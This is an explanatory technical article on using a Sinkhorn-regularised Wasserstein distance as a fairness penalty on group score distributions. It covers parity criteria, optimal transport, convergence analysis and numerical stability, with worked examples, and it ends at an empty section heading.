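# Sinkhorn-regularised Wasserstein distance as a training penalty for differences between group score distributions

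## Score distributions, group gaps and the 1-Wasserstein distance

Many machine-learning models give each person they assess a score, such as the probability that an applicant will repay a loan or that a patient has a disease. The distribution of these scores often differs considerably between groups, such as women and men or younger and older applicants. One way to reduce the difference during training is to add a Sinkhorn-regularised Wasserstein penalty to the training loss, which otherwise measures only prediction error. The penalty grows with the distance between the groups' score distributions, so training pushes down both error and distance. This distance, called the 1-Wasserstein distance or W1, comes from optimal transport, the mathematical study of how to move mass from one arrangement to another most efficiently. Developers approximate W1 with an algorithm named after the mathematician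 Richard Sinkhorn.

*Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (Franks and Miroshnikov, 2025) sorts remedies for group differences into pre-processing, which changes the data, in-processing, which changes the training, and post-processing, which adjusts a finished model. A penalty in the loss is in-processing. Deleting the sensitive attribute (race, sex, age band) from the model's inputs would be simpler, but *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejects this "fairness through unawareness" because other inputs often predict the attribute. A penalty on the scores avoids this problem because it applies to the output, whatever inputs produced it.

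### From a score to a decision

A score S between 0 and 1 becomes a decision when someone picks a cut-off τ. The decision is positive if S > τ and negative otherwise. A lender who raises τ turns away more people who would default but also more who would repay, so the choice of τ depends on what each kind of mistake costs. One model therefore yields a range of classifiers, one for each cut-off, each with its own acceptance rates.

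For two groups A and B, the threshold gap at τ is the difference between those rates:

gap(τ) = |P(S > τ in group A) − P(S > τ in group B)|

Suppose group A has two people with scores 0.2 and 0.6, group B has two people with scores 0.4 and 0.9, and each person carries half of their group's weight. At a cut-off of 0.5, one person in each group gets a positive decision, so the gap in positive decision rates is 0. At 0.3, one person in A and both people in B pass, so the gap is 0.5. At 0.7, nobody in A passes and one person in B does, so the gap is again 0.5. An auditor who checked only the customary default of 0.5 would find no gap.

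This matters because cut-offs change. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of college admissions, where the cut-off has to change with the numbers of places and applicants each year, and medical diagnosis, where a doctor may adjust it for a patient with a family history of the disease. In consumer lending, Franks and Miroshnikov observe that the people building a model often do not know which cut-off the business will eventually use.

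### Demographic parity, its strong form, and equalised odds

Demographic parity holds when the groups have equal shares of positive decisions at the cut-off in use, so that gap(τ) = 0 for that one τ. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) proposes a more demanding criterion called strong demographic parity, which requires the score to be statistically independent of the group, so that both groups have identical score distributions. This is equivalent to gap(τ) = 0 at every τ, because two distributions are identical exactly when they put equal shares above every cut-off.

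The word "strong" can mislead slightly, because papers contrast it with different weaker notions. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) contrasts it with a "weak" parity under which the groups have equal average scores. Equal averages are convenient to impose during training, since an average is a smooth function of the scores while a count of people above a cut-off is not. However, groups with equal averages can still have quite different decision rates, as the numbers below show.

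Equalised odds brings in the true outcome Y, for instance whether the person did repay. Hardt and colleagues define it as independence of decision and group conditional on Y. With yes-or-no decisions and outcomes this comes to two equations:

P(positive decision | group A, Y = y) = P(positive decision | group B, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The equation for y = 1 equates the groups' true positive rates (among people who would repay, the share who get the loan), and the equation for y = 0 equates their false positive rates. If the score is independent of the group among people with the same outcome, equalised odds holds at every cut-off.

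Hardt and colleagues criticise demographic parity for two reasons, both of which they trace to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. First, a lender can satisfy it by accepting well-qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, provided the acceptance rates match. Second, when the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect predictor violates it, whereas equalised odds always permits a perfect predictor.

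A classifier cannot in general satisfy both statistical parity and equalised odds when base rates differ. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members with Y = 1. The group's share of positive decisions is p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of the other would repay, and a classifier has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both. Equalised odds holds, but the classifier accepts 56% of the first group and 38% of the second. Making those shares equal while keeping common rates requires (0.6 − 0.3)·(TPR − FPR) = 0, hence TPR = FPR. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) derives this result for any pair of unequal base rates. A classifier with TPR = FPR accepts people who would repay and people who would not at the same rate, so it is useless to a lender.

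So a developer has to choose between demographic parity and comparing groups among people with the same outcome. Penalising the distance between groups' overall score distributions promotes demographic parity, which is easiest to defend where nobody trusts the recorded outcomes, since it doesn't use them. Where the outcomes are reliable, Hardt and colleagues' argument for conditioning on them is stronger, and a developer can measure the same distance separately among people with Y = 1 and among people with Y = 0.

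### Transport plans, costs and W1

Penalising a departure from strong demographic parity requires a measure of the distance between two distributions. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) lists three candidates from the literature: the Wasserstein, total variation and Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances. All three are zero exactly when the distributions coincide, but they behave very differently when the distributions differ, as they do for nearly all of training.

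Imagine group A's scores as a pile of sand with total weight one, spread along the line from 0 to 1, and group B's scores as another pile of the same weight. W1 is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) traces this problem to Gaspard Monge, who posed it in 1781 and required all the sand at one point to go to a single destination. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich relaxed the problem so that sand from one point could go to several destinations, and this is the version in use. Splitting the sand matters here because groups seldom have equal numbers of members, so their scores can't be matched one to one.

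The formal statement needs two tables. Let group A have scores s₁, …, sₙ with weights a₁, …, aₙ that add up to 1, and group B scores t₁, …, tₘ with weights b₁, …, bₘ that also add up to 1. The cost matrix C holds the distances Cᵢⱼ = |sᵢ − tⱼ|. A transport plan P holds in cell (i, j) the amount of mass that travels from sᵢ to tⱼ. Its entries are never negative, row i adds up to aᵢ, and column j adds up to bⱼ, so that all of A's mass leaves and exactly B's mass arrives. Then

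W1(A, B) = the minimum over all transport plans P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

W1 is the smallest average distance scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. A valid plan always exists because the independent plan Pᵢⱼ = aᵢbⱼ satisfies the row and column conditions.

For the four people above, the cost matrix is:

| | B: 0.4 | B: 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| A: 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

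Every row and column of the plan must add up to one half, so a single number fixes the whole plan. Call it p, the mass that goes from 0.2 to 0.4. The mass from 0.6 to 0.9 must then also be p, and the other two cells each hold ½ − p. The cost works out as

0.2p + 0.7(½ − p) + 0.2(½ − p) + 0.3p = 0.45 − 0.4p

with p anywhere between 0 and ½. At p = 0 the plan matches 0.2 with 0.9 and 0.6 with 0.4, and it costs 0.45. The independent plan has p = ¼ and costs 0.35. The cheapest plan has p = ½, which matches the lower score in A with the lower score in B and the higher with the higher. It costs ½(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.25, so W1 = 0.25. (The entropic approximation that Sinkhorn's algorithm computes settles on a p somewhat short of ½.)

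It is no accident that the best plan was a clean one-to-one matching. The cost is linear in the plan, so its minimum lies at a corner of the set of allowed plans, and for groups of equal size with equal weights Peyré and Cuturi show that the corners are precisely the one-to-one matchings. On a line one can say which matching wins. Take two scores s ≤ s′ in A and two scores t ≤ t′ in B. Matching them in order never costs more than matching them crosswise: |s − t| + |s′ − t′| ≤ |s − t′| + |s′ − t|. In the example the two sides are 0.5 and 0.9. Undoing every crossing leaves the sorted matching, and hence, for two groups of n people each,

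W1 = (1/n) Σᵢ |s₍ᵢ₎ − t₍ᵢ₎|

where s₍ᵢ₎ and t₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest scores in each group. For groups of different sizes one compares quantiles in place of ranks. Let F(τ) be the share of a group with scores at or below τ, its cumulative distribution, and let F⁻¹(u) be the score below which a fraction u of the group lies. Then W1 is the integral of |F_A⁻¹(u) − F_B⁻¹(u)| over u from 0 to 1.

There is a second formula, which does without any matching:

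W1 = ∫ |F_A(τ) − F_B(τ)| dτ

This is the area between the two cumulative curves. In the example, both curves are step functions. F_A jumps by one half at 0.2 and again at 0.6, and F_B jumps by one half at 0.4 and again at 0.9.

| Range of τ | F_A | F_B | Difference | Width | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
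| 0.6 to 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The areas add up to 0.25, in agreement with the sorted matching.

### Why W1 is an average threshold gap

The "Difference" column of that table repeats the gaps computed earlier, which are 0.5 at a cut-off of 0.3, zero at 0.5, and 0.5 at 0.7. More generally, Jiang and colleagues show that for scores in [0, 1], W1 equals the threshold gap averaged over cut-offs drawn uniformly from [0, 1].

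Their proof begins with the quantile formula. Draw both cumulative curves in the unit square, with cut-offs along the horizontal axis and shares of people up the vertical one. At each height u, the horizontal distance between the curves is |F_A⁻¹(u) − F_B⁻¹(u)|, so the quantile formula adds up the region between the curves in horizontal slices. Vertical slices of the same region have length |F_A(τ) − F_B(τ)|, and they must add up to the same area. The cut-offs run over an interval of length 1, so the integral over τ is also the mean of |F_A(τ) − F_B(τ)| for a uniformly random τ. Finally, the share of people above τ is one minus the share at or below it, which leaves the absolute difference unchanged:

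W1 = E[ |P(S > τ in group A) − P(S > τ in group B)| ], with τ uniform on [0, 1]

Jiang and colleagues prove the slicing step for cumulative curves that are differentiable and invertible. The cumulative curve of a finite sample is a step function, which is neither. The result still holds in that case, since Peyré and Cuturi state both formulas for any distributions on the real line.

The identity also follows without drawing curves, from another observation in the 2019 proof. When a person's score moves from s to t, the decision about that person changes only if the cut-off lies between s and t, which has probability |s − t| for a uniform cut-off. The cost of a transport plan is therefore the expected share of people whose decision flips when their scores move according to the plan. At any fixed cut-off, the threshold gap is the net flow of mass across it, which cannot exceed the total flow,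 so the average gap is at most the cost of any plan. The sorted plan never moves mass across a cut-off in both directions, because two such movements would be a crossing of the kind that sorting removes. Net and total flow are therefore equal under this plan, and the average gap equals its cost, which is W1. In the example, moving 0.2 to 0.4 flips a decision for 20% of cut-offs and moving 0.6 to 0.9 flips one for 30%. Each move involves half the group, so the total is again 0.25.

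This identity gives W1 a meaning as a fairness measure outside optimal transport. Franks and Miroshnikov interpret it as the average difference in acceptance rates across possible decision policies, and Han and colleagues call the same quantity the "area between cumulative density function curves". W1 also captures differences that a gap in average scores can miss. The mean of a score in [0, 1] is the integral of P(S > τ) over τ, so the difference between two groups' means is the integral of the signed gap in acceptance rates, in which a lead for A at some cut-offs cancels a lead for B at others. W1 integrates the absolute gap, so these leads don't cancel. The mean gap therefore never exceeds W1, and the two are equal when one group is ahead or level at every cut-off, as B is in the example (0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25).

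When the curves cross, W1 can be much larger than the gap in means. In a toy example from Han and colleagues, one group has four people who score 0.4 and one who scores 0.9, and the other has six people who all score 0.5. Both means are 0.5, but W1 is 0.16, and at any cut-off between 0.4 and 0.5 one fifth of the first group passes and all of the second does. Han and colleagues also trained a neural network on ACS-Employment, a prediction task built from US census survey records, with and without a penalty on the gap in mean scores between men and women. Over ten runs, the penalty cut that gap from 6.73 to 0.39 percentage points. W1, on the same scale, fell only from 7.12 to 3.30, so most of the remaining difference did not show up in the means.

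The identity concerns differences in acceptance rates, but regulators and lawyers often look at the ratio of the two rates, the adverse impact ratio, and W1 is not an average of that ratio. The uniform weighting of cut-offs is also a convention. Franks and Miroshnikov note that rescaling the scores changes W1, even if everyone keeps the same rank. In the example, squaring all four scores leaves the order of the four people unchanged but raises W1 from 0.25 to 0.285. If a lender's cut-offs all sit near 0.9, an average over the whole range can hide a large gap there.

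### Samples with no values in common

During training, the developer has only a finite list of scores from each group, not the true score distributions. Because a network's outputs are essentially continuous, the two lists usually have no values in common, as in the running example. Jiang and colleagues say they chose a Wasserstein distance for this reason, since it remains well defined and computable for such samples.

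The Kullback–Leibler divergence, probably the most familiar measure of difference between distributions, is infinite for these two groups. For discrete distributions it is the sum, over the scores x that occur in A, of a(x)·log(a(x)/b(x)), where a(x) and b(x) are the weights that A and B put on x. Group A puts weight one half on 0.2 and group B puts none there, so the sum contains the logarithm of one half divided by zero. If B's scores were 0.21 and 0.61, W1 would be only 0.01, but the divergence would still be infinite. Total variation has a milder form of this defect. It is finite, but as Peyré and Cuturi point out, it equals 2, its maximum in their convention, for any two samples with no overlap, however far apart they are.

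Smoothing each sample into a density first makes both measures usable, but requires choosing how much to smooth. Han and colleagues do this for their own density-based measure, the area between the smoothed densities. The mean squared error of its estimate shrinks in proportion to N^(−4/5), where N is the number of people, which is slower than the 1/N rate for the area between cumulative curves. The entropic approximation to W1 also introduces a smoothing parameter.

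The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest threshold gap at any cut-off, is also finite for disjoint samples, so finiteness alone is not a reason to prefer W1. But suppose that, in the example, training lowers B's top score from 0.9 to 0.7, closer to A's 0.6. W1 falls from 0.25 to 0.15, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance stays at 0.5, which is the gap at any cut-off between 0.6 and 0.7. Training proceeds by many small adjustments, so it needs a penalty that falls when an adjustment closes only part of the distance.

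## Computing the distance with Sinkhorn iterations

Finding W1 is a linear programme, because the transport cost and the conditions on the plan are both linear in the plan's entries. With n scores in group A and m in group B, it has nm unknowns and n + m equations. Standard solvers find the exact answer, but slowly when the groups are large. According to Cuturi's *Sinkhorn Distances* (2013), comparing two histograms of d bins takes on the order of d³ log d operations or more for a general cost matrix. Sorting is much faster for scores, but Cuturi's method also works for data that do not lie on a line. It adds one term to the objective and solves the altered problem with a short loop.

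### The entropy term

The altered problem is

OT_ε(A, B) = the minimum over all transport plans P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + ε Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log( Pᵢⱼ / (aᵢbⱼ) )

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from the independent plan aᵢbⱼ. It is zero for the independent plan and positive for every other, so it moves the solution away from a one-to-one matching and towards a plan that spreads each person's mass over everyone in the other group. A larger regularisation strength ε makes this effect stronger. Peyré and Cuturi prove that as ε goes to 0, the plan tends to an exact optimal plan (the most spread-out one, if there are several), and that as ε grows without bound, it tends to the independent plan. They trace the idea to transport research of the 1960s, where an entropy term gave more realistic forecasts because real traffic was more diffuse than the optimal plans, which use only a few routes.

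Software packages define this term differently. Cuturi subtracts ε times the entropy H(P) = −Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ. For any valid plan the Kullback–Leibler term equals H(a) + H(b) − H(P), so the two objectives differ by a constant and have the same minimiser but different minimum values. In the running example (A scores 0.2 and 0.6, B scores 0.4 and 0.9) at ε = 0.1, the Kullback–Leibler form gives 0.307 and the entropy form gives 0.168, which is below the true W1 of 0.25. The bounds further down hold only for the Kullback–Leibler form.

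### The form of the solution

The slope of x log x is minus infinity at x = 0, so moving a little mass into an empty cell always pays, and the best plan has no zero entries. The conditions Pᵢⱼ ≥ 0 therefore never bind, which leaves only the row and column sums. Attach a multiplier fᵢ to each row condition and gⱼ to each column condition. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to Pᵢⱼ to zero gives

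Cᵢⱼ + ε log( Pᵢⱼ / (aᵢbⱼ) ) + ε − fᵢ − gⱼ = 0

The lone ε is a constant, and fᵢ can absorb it. Solving for the plan,

Pᵢⱼ = aᵢ bⱼ exp( (fᵢ + gⱼ − Cᵢⱼ)/ε ) = uᵢ Kᵢⱼ vⱼ

where Kᵢⱼ = exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε), uᵢ = aᵢ exp(fᵢ/ε) and vⱼ = bⱼ exp(gⱼ/ε). The matrix K, or kernel, is near 1 where two scores are close compared with ε and near 0 where they are many multiples of ε apart. The unknowns have shrunk from nm plan entries to n + m multipliers. The objective is strictly convex, so there is only one such plan.

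In the two-by-two example this form is enough to solve the problem by hand. As before, the diagonal entries (0.2 to 0.4, and 0.6 to 0.9) both equal p and the other two equal ½ − p. In the ratio P₁₁P₂₂ / (P₁₂P₂₁) all the multipliers cancel:

p² / (½ − p)² = K₁₁K₂₂ / (K₁₂K₂₁) = exp( (0.7 + 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.3)/ε ) = e^(0.4/ε)

Taking the square root and solving for p,

p = ½ · e^(0.2/ε) / (1 + e^(0.2/ε))

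At ε = 0.1 the diagonal entries of the plan are 0.440 and the off-diagonal entries are 0.060. The transport part, Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ without the entropy term, is 0.274, and OT_ε is 0.307. At ε = 1 the plan is close to independent, with 0.275 on the diagonal and 0.225 off it. The transport part rises to 0.340 and OT_ε to 0.345.

### The two alternating updates

Larger problems have no closed form, but the conditions on u and v suggest a procedure. The plan's i-th row sum is uᵢ(Kv)ᵢ, which must equal aᵢ, and its j-th column sum is vⱼ(Kᵀu)ⱼ, which must equal bⱼ. If v is fixed, the first condition determines u, and if u is fixed, the second determines v. Sinkhorn iterations apply the two in turn:

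uᵢ ← aᵢ / (Kv)ᵢ  and then  vⱼ ← bⱼ / (Kᵀu)ⱼ

The row update makes every row sum correct but usually makes the column sums wrong. The column update then corrects the column sums and makes the row sums wrong again, though by less than before. A "sweep" is one row update followed by one column update.

Peyré and Cuturi trace the procedure, which statisticians call iterative proportional fitting, to papers from 1912 and 1937. Sinkhorn proved in 1964 that row and column multipliers can rescale any matrix of positive entries to have prescribed row and column sums, and that alternately rescaling the rows and columns converges to those multipliers. Cuturi showed that the procedure suits modern hardware well because each update is a matrix–vector product. On random problems with large histograms, it ran more than 100,000 times faster than two established exact solvers on the same processor.

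For the example at ε = 0.1, the first row of the kernel is e⁻² = 0.1353 and e⁻⁷ = 0.0009, and the second is e⁻² = 0.1353 and e⁻³ = 0.0498. The iteration starts with v = (½, ½). Then Kv = (0.0681, 0.0926), and dividing 0.5 by each entry gives u = (7.34, 5.40). The resulting plan has correct row sums, but its first column holds 0.862 of the mass instead of 0.5. The column update gives v = (0.290, 1.814), which corrects the column sums but changes the row sums to 0.300 and 0.700. The results of three sweeps follow, where the marginal error is the sum of the absolute differences between the plan's row and column sums and their targets.

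| After | 0.2→0.4 | 0.2→0.9 | 0.6→0.4 | 0.6→0.9 | Marginal error | Σ P·C | Σ a·f + Σ b·g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rows, sweep 1 | 0.497 | 0.003 | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.724 | 0.215 | 0.253 |
| columns, sweep 1 | 0.288 | 0.012 | 0.212 | 0.488 | 0.400 | 0.255 | 0.291 |
| rows, sweep 2 | 0.480 | 0.020 | 0.151 | 0.349 | 0.262 | 0.245 | 0.299 |
| columns, sweep 2 | 0.380 | 0.027 | 0.120 | 0.473 | 0.185 | 0.261 | 0.303 |
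| rows, sweep 3 | 0.466 | 0.034 | 0.101 | 0.399 | 0.135 | 0.257 | 0.305 |
| columns, sweep 3 | 0.411 | 0.039 | 0.089 | 0.461 | 0.101 | 0.266 | 0.305 |
| limit | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.440 | 0 | 0.274 | 0.307 |

The last column is a second way to compute OT_ε. At the solution, log(Pᵢⱼ/(aᵢbⱼ)) = (fᵢ + gⱼ − Cᵢⱼ)/ε. Substituting this into the entropy term cancels the transport cost and leaves

OT_ε = Σᵢ aᵢfᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼgⱼ

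Peyré and Cuturi show that each update maximises the dual objective over one set of multipliers while holding the other fixed. The maximum of the dual problem is OT_ε, so the values in the last column rise at every step and never exceed it. After three sweeps the value is within half a percent of its limit, but the marginal error is still 0.1.

### How far OT_ε is from W1

For two groups of n equally weighted scores,

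W1 ≤ OT_ε ≤ W1 + ε log n

The lower bound holds because the Kullback–Leibler term is never negative and no valid plan has a transport cost below W1. The upper bound holds because the minimum cannot exceed the objective's value at the sorted matching. That plan has transport cost W1, and it puts mass 1/n in each of n cells where the independent plan puts 1/n², so its Kullback–Leibler term is n · (1/n) · log n = log n. If the groups have different sizes, the same bound holds with the smaller size in place of n, because a plan's divergence from the independent plan cannot exceed the entropy of either group's weights.

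| ε | Diagonal entry | Transport part | OT_ε | W1 + ε log 2 | Error factor per sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.340 | 0.345 | 0.943 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.440 | 0.274 | 0.307 | 0.319 | 0.580 |
| 0.05 | 0.491 | 0.254 | 0.284 | 0.285 | 0.929 |
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.257 | 0.257 | 1 − 8×10⁻⁹ |

The example respects both bounds at every ε. At ε = 1 the upper bound is useless, and a better one comes from the independent plan, whose entropy term is zero: OT_ε can never exceed its cost, here 0.35. At small ε the bound in the table is nearly exact. With 128 people per group, log n is 4.85, so a developer who wants a guarantee that OT_ε is within 0.01 of W1 needs ε of about 0.002. (A related consequence of the entropy term is that OT_ε is generally above zero even for two identical groups.)

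The transport part approaches W1 faster than OT_ε does. In the example, its excess over W1 is 0.2/(1 + e^(0.2/ε)), which is 0.024 at ε = 0.1 and 4×10⁻¹⁰ at ε = 0.01, while the excess of OT_ε at ε = 0.01 is still 0.007. *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming* (Weed, 2018) explains the two regimes. In general, the excess cost of the entropic plan is at most ε times the range of possible entropies, or ε log n here. But once ε is small compared with the gap Δ between the cheapest corner plan and the next cheapest, the excess shrinks exponentially, roughly like Δ·exp(−Δ/ε) when the total mass is 1. This happens when ε is below Δ/(1 + log n). In the example, Δ = 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.2, so the threshold is about 0.12.

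With realistic numbers of people, a developer should expect the slow regime, because the fast one requires too small an ε. Exchanging the partners of two neighbouring pairs in the sorted matching raises the average cost by at most 2/n times the distance between neighbours. For 128 scores spread evenly over [0, 1], that is about 0.0001, so the threshold is near ε = 0.00002. Cuturi's measurements on pairs of handwritten-digit images are consistent with this: even with weak regularisation, the transport part stayed about 10% above the exact distance. Cuturi did not regard this as a fault, since the regularised distance classified the digits better than the exact one.

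### Why small ε needs more sweeps

Each sweep multiplies the error in the scaling vectors by at most a fixed factor. Peyré and Cuturi present the proof, which goes back to Franklin and Lorenz in 1989. It measures the distance between two positive vectors with the Hilbert metric, the logarithm of the largest ratio between their relative entries, which ignores an overall rescaling of either vector. Multiplication by a positive matrix K shrinks this distance by at least the factor

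λ = (√η − 1)/(√η + 1), where η is the largest value of KᵢₖKⱼₗ / (KⱼₖKᵢₗ)

Dividing by the result leaves the distance unchanged, and each sweep contains two multiplications, so the factor per sweep is λ². The more uneven the kernel, the closer λ is to 1. In the example, √η = e^(0.2/ε), which gives the factors in the last column of the table above. The error falls by a factor of ten about every four sweeps at ε = 0.1 and about every 31 sweeps at ε = 0.05.

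For scores anywhere in [0, 1], √η can be as large as e^(1/ε), and then 1 − λ² is roughly 4e^(−1/ε). At ε = 0.1, this guarantees only one more correct decimal digit every 12,700 sweeps. Peyré and Cuturi call the global rate pessimistic in most cases and accurate mainly for cost matrices that look random. When a smooth map carries one distribution onto the other, the convergence rate in the final iterations is much better, because 1 minus the convergence factor shrinks in proportion to ε instead of exponentially in 1/ε.

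Even when the final convergence rate is very slow, the early sweeps may reduce the error enough. At ε = 0.01 the factor in the example implies about 280 million sweeps for each further decimal digit, but the marginal error falls faster at first. The kernel entry between 0.2 and 0.9 is e⁻⁷⁰, which is effectively zero for a long time. Setting it to zero makes the updates easy to follow. If x is the mass in the cell from 0.6 to 0.4 after one row update, the next row update leaves x/(1 + 4x), so 1/x grows by 4 per sweep, and the marginal error after k sweeps is 1/(2k). Fifty sweeps bring it to 0.01 and five hundred to 0.001. Wang (2026) proves in *Sharp O(1/k) convergence rate for the Sinkhorn algorithm via a local analysis* that the error falls at least this fast, up to a constant, whenever a valid plan exists, even if some cells are forbidden. Earlier work had shown that the algorithm cannot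 converge at a faster rate when the limiting plan leaves some permitted cell empty, as it does here.

The value of OT_ε converges in fewer iterations than the transport plan. At ε = 0.01, Σ a·f + Σ b·g is 0.2535 after one sweep, against a limit of 0.2569, and after fifty sweeps it is only 0.00005 below the limit. *Effective dynamics of the Sinkhorn algorithm* (Wang, 2026) proves more generally that, for a fixed pair of distributions and small ε, about 1/ε iterations bring the dual value to within order ε of its optimum, up to logarithmic factors, where earlier analyses suggested 1/ε². The constants depend on the weights and costs. This suits a penalty, which adds only the value to the loss, though the plan may still be inaccurate.

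### Underflow and the log-domain version

The loop over u and v often fails numerically before slow convergence becomes a problem. 32-bit floating-point numbers cannot represent positive values much smaller than 10⁻⁴⁵, so exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) rounds to zero once the cost exceeds about 100ε. For scores in [0, 1], this starts to happen when ε falls to about 0.01. A few zeros do little harm, but if a whole row of K is zero, (Kv)ᵢ is also zero and the update divides by it. In the example at ε = 0.001, the largest kernel entry is e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷, so every entry rounds to zero and the first update fails.

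The remedy is to store the multipliers f and g instead of u and v. Taking logarithms of the two updates gives

fᵢ ← −ε log Σⱼ bⱼ exp( (gⱼ − Cᵢⱼ)/ε )
gⱼ ← −ε log Σᵢ aᵢ exp( (fᵢ − Cᵢⱼ)/ε )

To evaluate such a logarithm safely, the program finds the largest exponent, takes it outside the sum, and exponentiates only the differences from it. The largest term is then 1 times its weight, and any terms that underflow are too small to affect the sum. In the case that failed above, f₁ = −0.001 · log(½e⁻²⁰⁰ + ½e⁻⁷⁰⁰) = 0.2 + 0.001 · log 2 = 0.2007. Peyré and Cuturi describe this operation as a soft minimum because, as ε goes to 0, the first update tends to fᵢ = minⱼ (Cᵢⱼ − gⱼ). The log-domain version produces the same sequence of plans as the original, but each sweep takes more computation because it needs an exponential for every cell and can't use a plain matrix product.

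In pseudocode, for groups of n and m scores:

```
input: scores s and t, weights a and b, strength ε, tolerance tol
C[i,j] = |s[i] − t[j]|
f[i] = 0 for all i;  g[j] = 0 for all j
repeat
    f[i] = −ε · log Σ_j b[j] · exp((g[j] − C[i,j]) / ε)   for all i
    g[j] = −ε · log Σ_i a[i] · exp((f[i] − C[i,j]) / ε)   for all j
    r[i] = Σ_j a[i] · b[j] · exp((f[i] + g[j] − C[i,j]) / ε)   for all i
until Σ_i |r[i] − a[i]| ≤ tol
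return Σ_i a[i] · f[i] + Σ_j b[j] · g[j]
```

The column sums are exact after the g update, so only the row sums r need checking. They don't have to be computed separately, because the next f update changes f[i] by exactly −ε log(r[i]/a[i]), which gives r[i].

### When to stop

The pseudocode decides when to stop using the marginal error in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute differences. Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet (2017) explain in *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* why the Euclidean norm is a poor substitute. Two distributions that each spread their mass evenly over n points, with no points in common, are as different as possible, but the Euclidean distance between them is only √(2/n), which is small when n is large.

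They also give a way to judge how much a given error matters. A plan with slightly wrong sums can be made valid by scaling down the rows that are too heavy, then the columns that are too heavy, and distributing the missing mass over the cells. This rounding changes the plan's entries by at most twice the marginal error in total. In the table, the plan after three sweeps rounds to 0.419 on the diagonal and 0.081 off it, at a cost of 0.282. Since the rounded plan is valid and costs at least W1, the transport part of an unfinished plan can lie below W1 by at most twice the marginal error times the largest cost. In the table it is below W1 after the first update, at 0.215, because a plan with the wrong sums can have a lower cost than any valid plan. For scores in [0, 1], a tolerance of 0.01 allows an understatement of up to 0.02. If the remaining distance between the groups is also about 0.02,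 the tolerance should be much tighter.

Cuturi recommends a fixed number of sweeps, chosen according to ε, because checking for convergence is slow on parallel hardware. He used 20 for the digit images. In the example, 20 sweeps leave a marginal error of about 0.00001 at ε = 0.1 but 0.025 at ε = 0.01. A developer who lowers ε to get closer to W1 without adding sweeps may end up with a less accurate plan.

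### Cost per sweep and complexity bounds

Each sweep passes over the n × m table twice. For two groups of 1,000 people, the table has a million cells, and doubling both groups quadruples the work. Each pass consists of independent sums, which graphics processors compute quickly.

Bounding the number of sweeps needed to approximate W1 itself, to within a cost error δ, is harder because ε has to shrink along with δ. Altschuler and colleagues gave the first proof that the total time is nearly linear in the size of the cost matrix. They set ε = δ/(4 log n) and stop when the marginal error is at most δ/(8L), where L is the largest cost. Their proof uses a potential function of the multipliers, which every update lowers by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target sums and the current ones. Pinsker's inequality bounds the ℓ1 distance by the square root of twice the divergence, so while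 the marginal error exceeds the tolerance, each update lowers the potential by at least a quarter of the squared tolerance. The potential can fall by no more than about 2 log n + L/ε, which limits the number of updates. Each update takes order n² operations, so the total time is of order n² L³ log n / δ³.

The bound describes how the amount of computation grows, but it does not predict running times. For 128 people per group, transport costs up to 1 and δ = 0.01, the constants in the proof give an upper limit of five billion updates. Cuturi's experiments used 20 sweeps, though they did not aim for such accuracy.

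Later work has improved the dependence on δ. In a 2018 paper also titled *Computational Optimal Transport*, Dvurechensky, Gasnikov and Kroshnin reduced the bound for Sinkhorn's algorithm to order n²/δ², ignoring logarithmic factors, and proposed an accelerated gradient method whose bound is the smaller of n^(9/4)/δ and n²/δ². Their Sinkhorn analysis required slightly altered group weights, but *Improved Complexity Analysis of the Sinkhorn and Greenkhorn Algorithms for Optimal Transport* (2023) obtained the same 1/δ² dependence for the unmodified algorithm. Greenkhorn, which Altschuler and colleagues introduced, updates only the row or column furthest from its target at each step. It outperformed the standard algorithm on images for the same amount of work.

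Another remedy is to keep the same updates but reduce ε as they run. The program starts with a large ε, where convergence is fast, and reuses the multipliers as the starting point for a smaller ε. *Dimension-Free Sinkhorn for Optimal Transport* (He, 2026) credits Chen and colleagues with proving that such a schedule converges exponentially fast.

He's own result gives a condition, for a fixed ε, under which a few very large costs need not slow the algorithm down. The condition depends on the share of each row's and each column's weight that lies on cells where C/ε is at most some moderate constant. If the smallest row share and the smallest column share add up to more than 1, as they do when every share is above half, the number of iterations grows only with log n and the logarithm of the required accuracy, however large the remaining costs are. In the running example at ε = 0.1, the values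 of C/ε are 2, 7, 2 and 3. With a constant of 3 the two shares add up to exactly 1 and the condition fails, while with 7 it holds. For scores between 0 and 1, the condition holds with a small constant when ε is comparable to the typical distance between the groups' scores. As ε shrinks, the constant has to grow, and the guarantee weakens.

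## Removing the entropic bias and choosing ε

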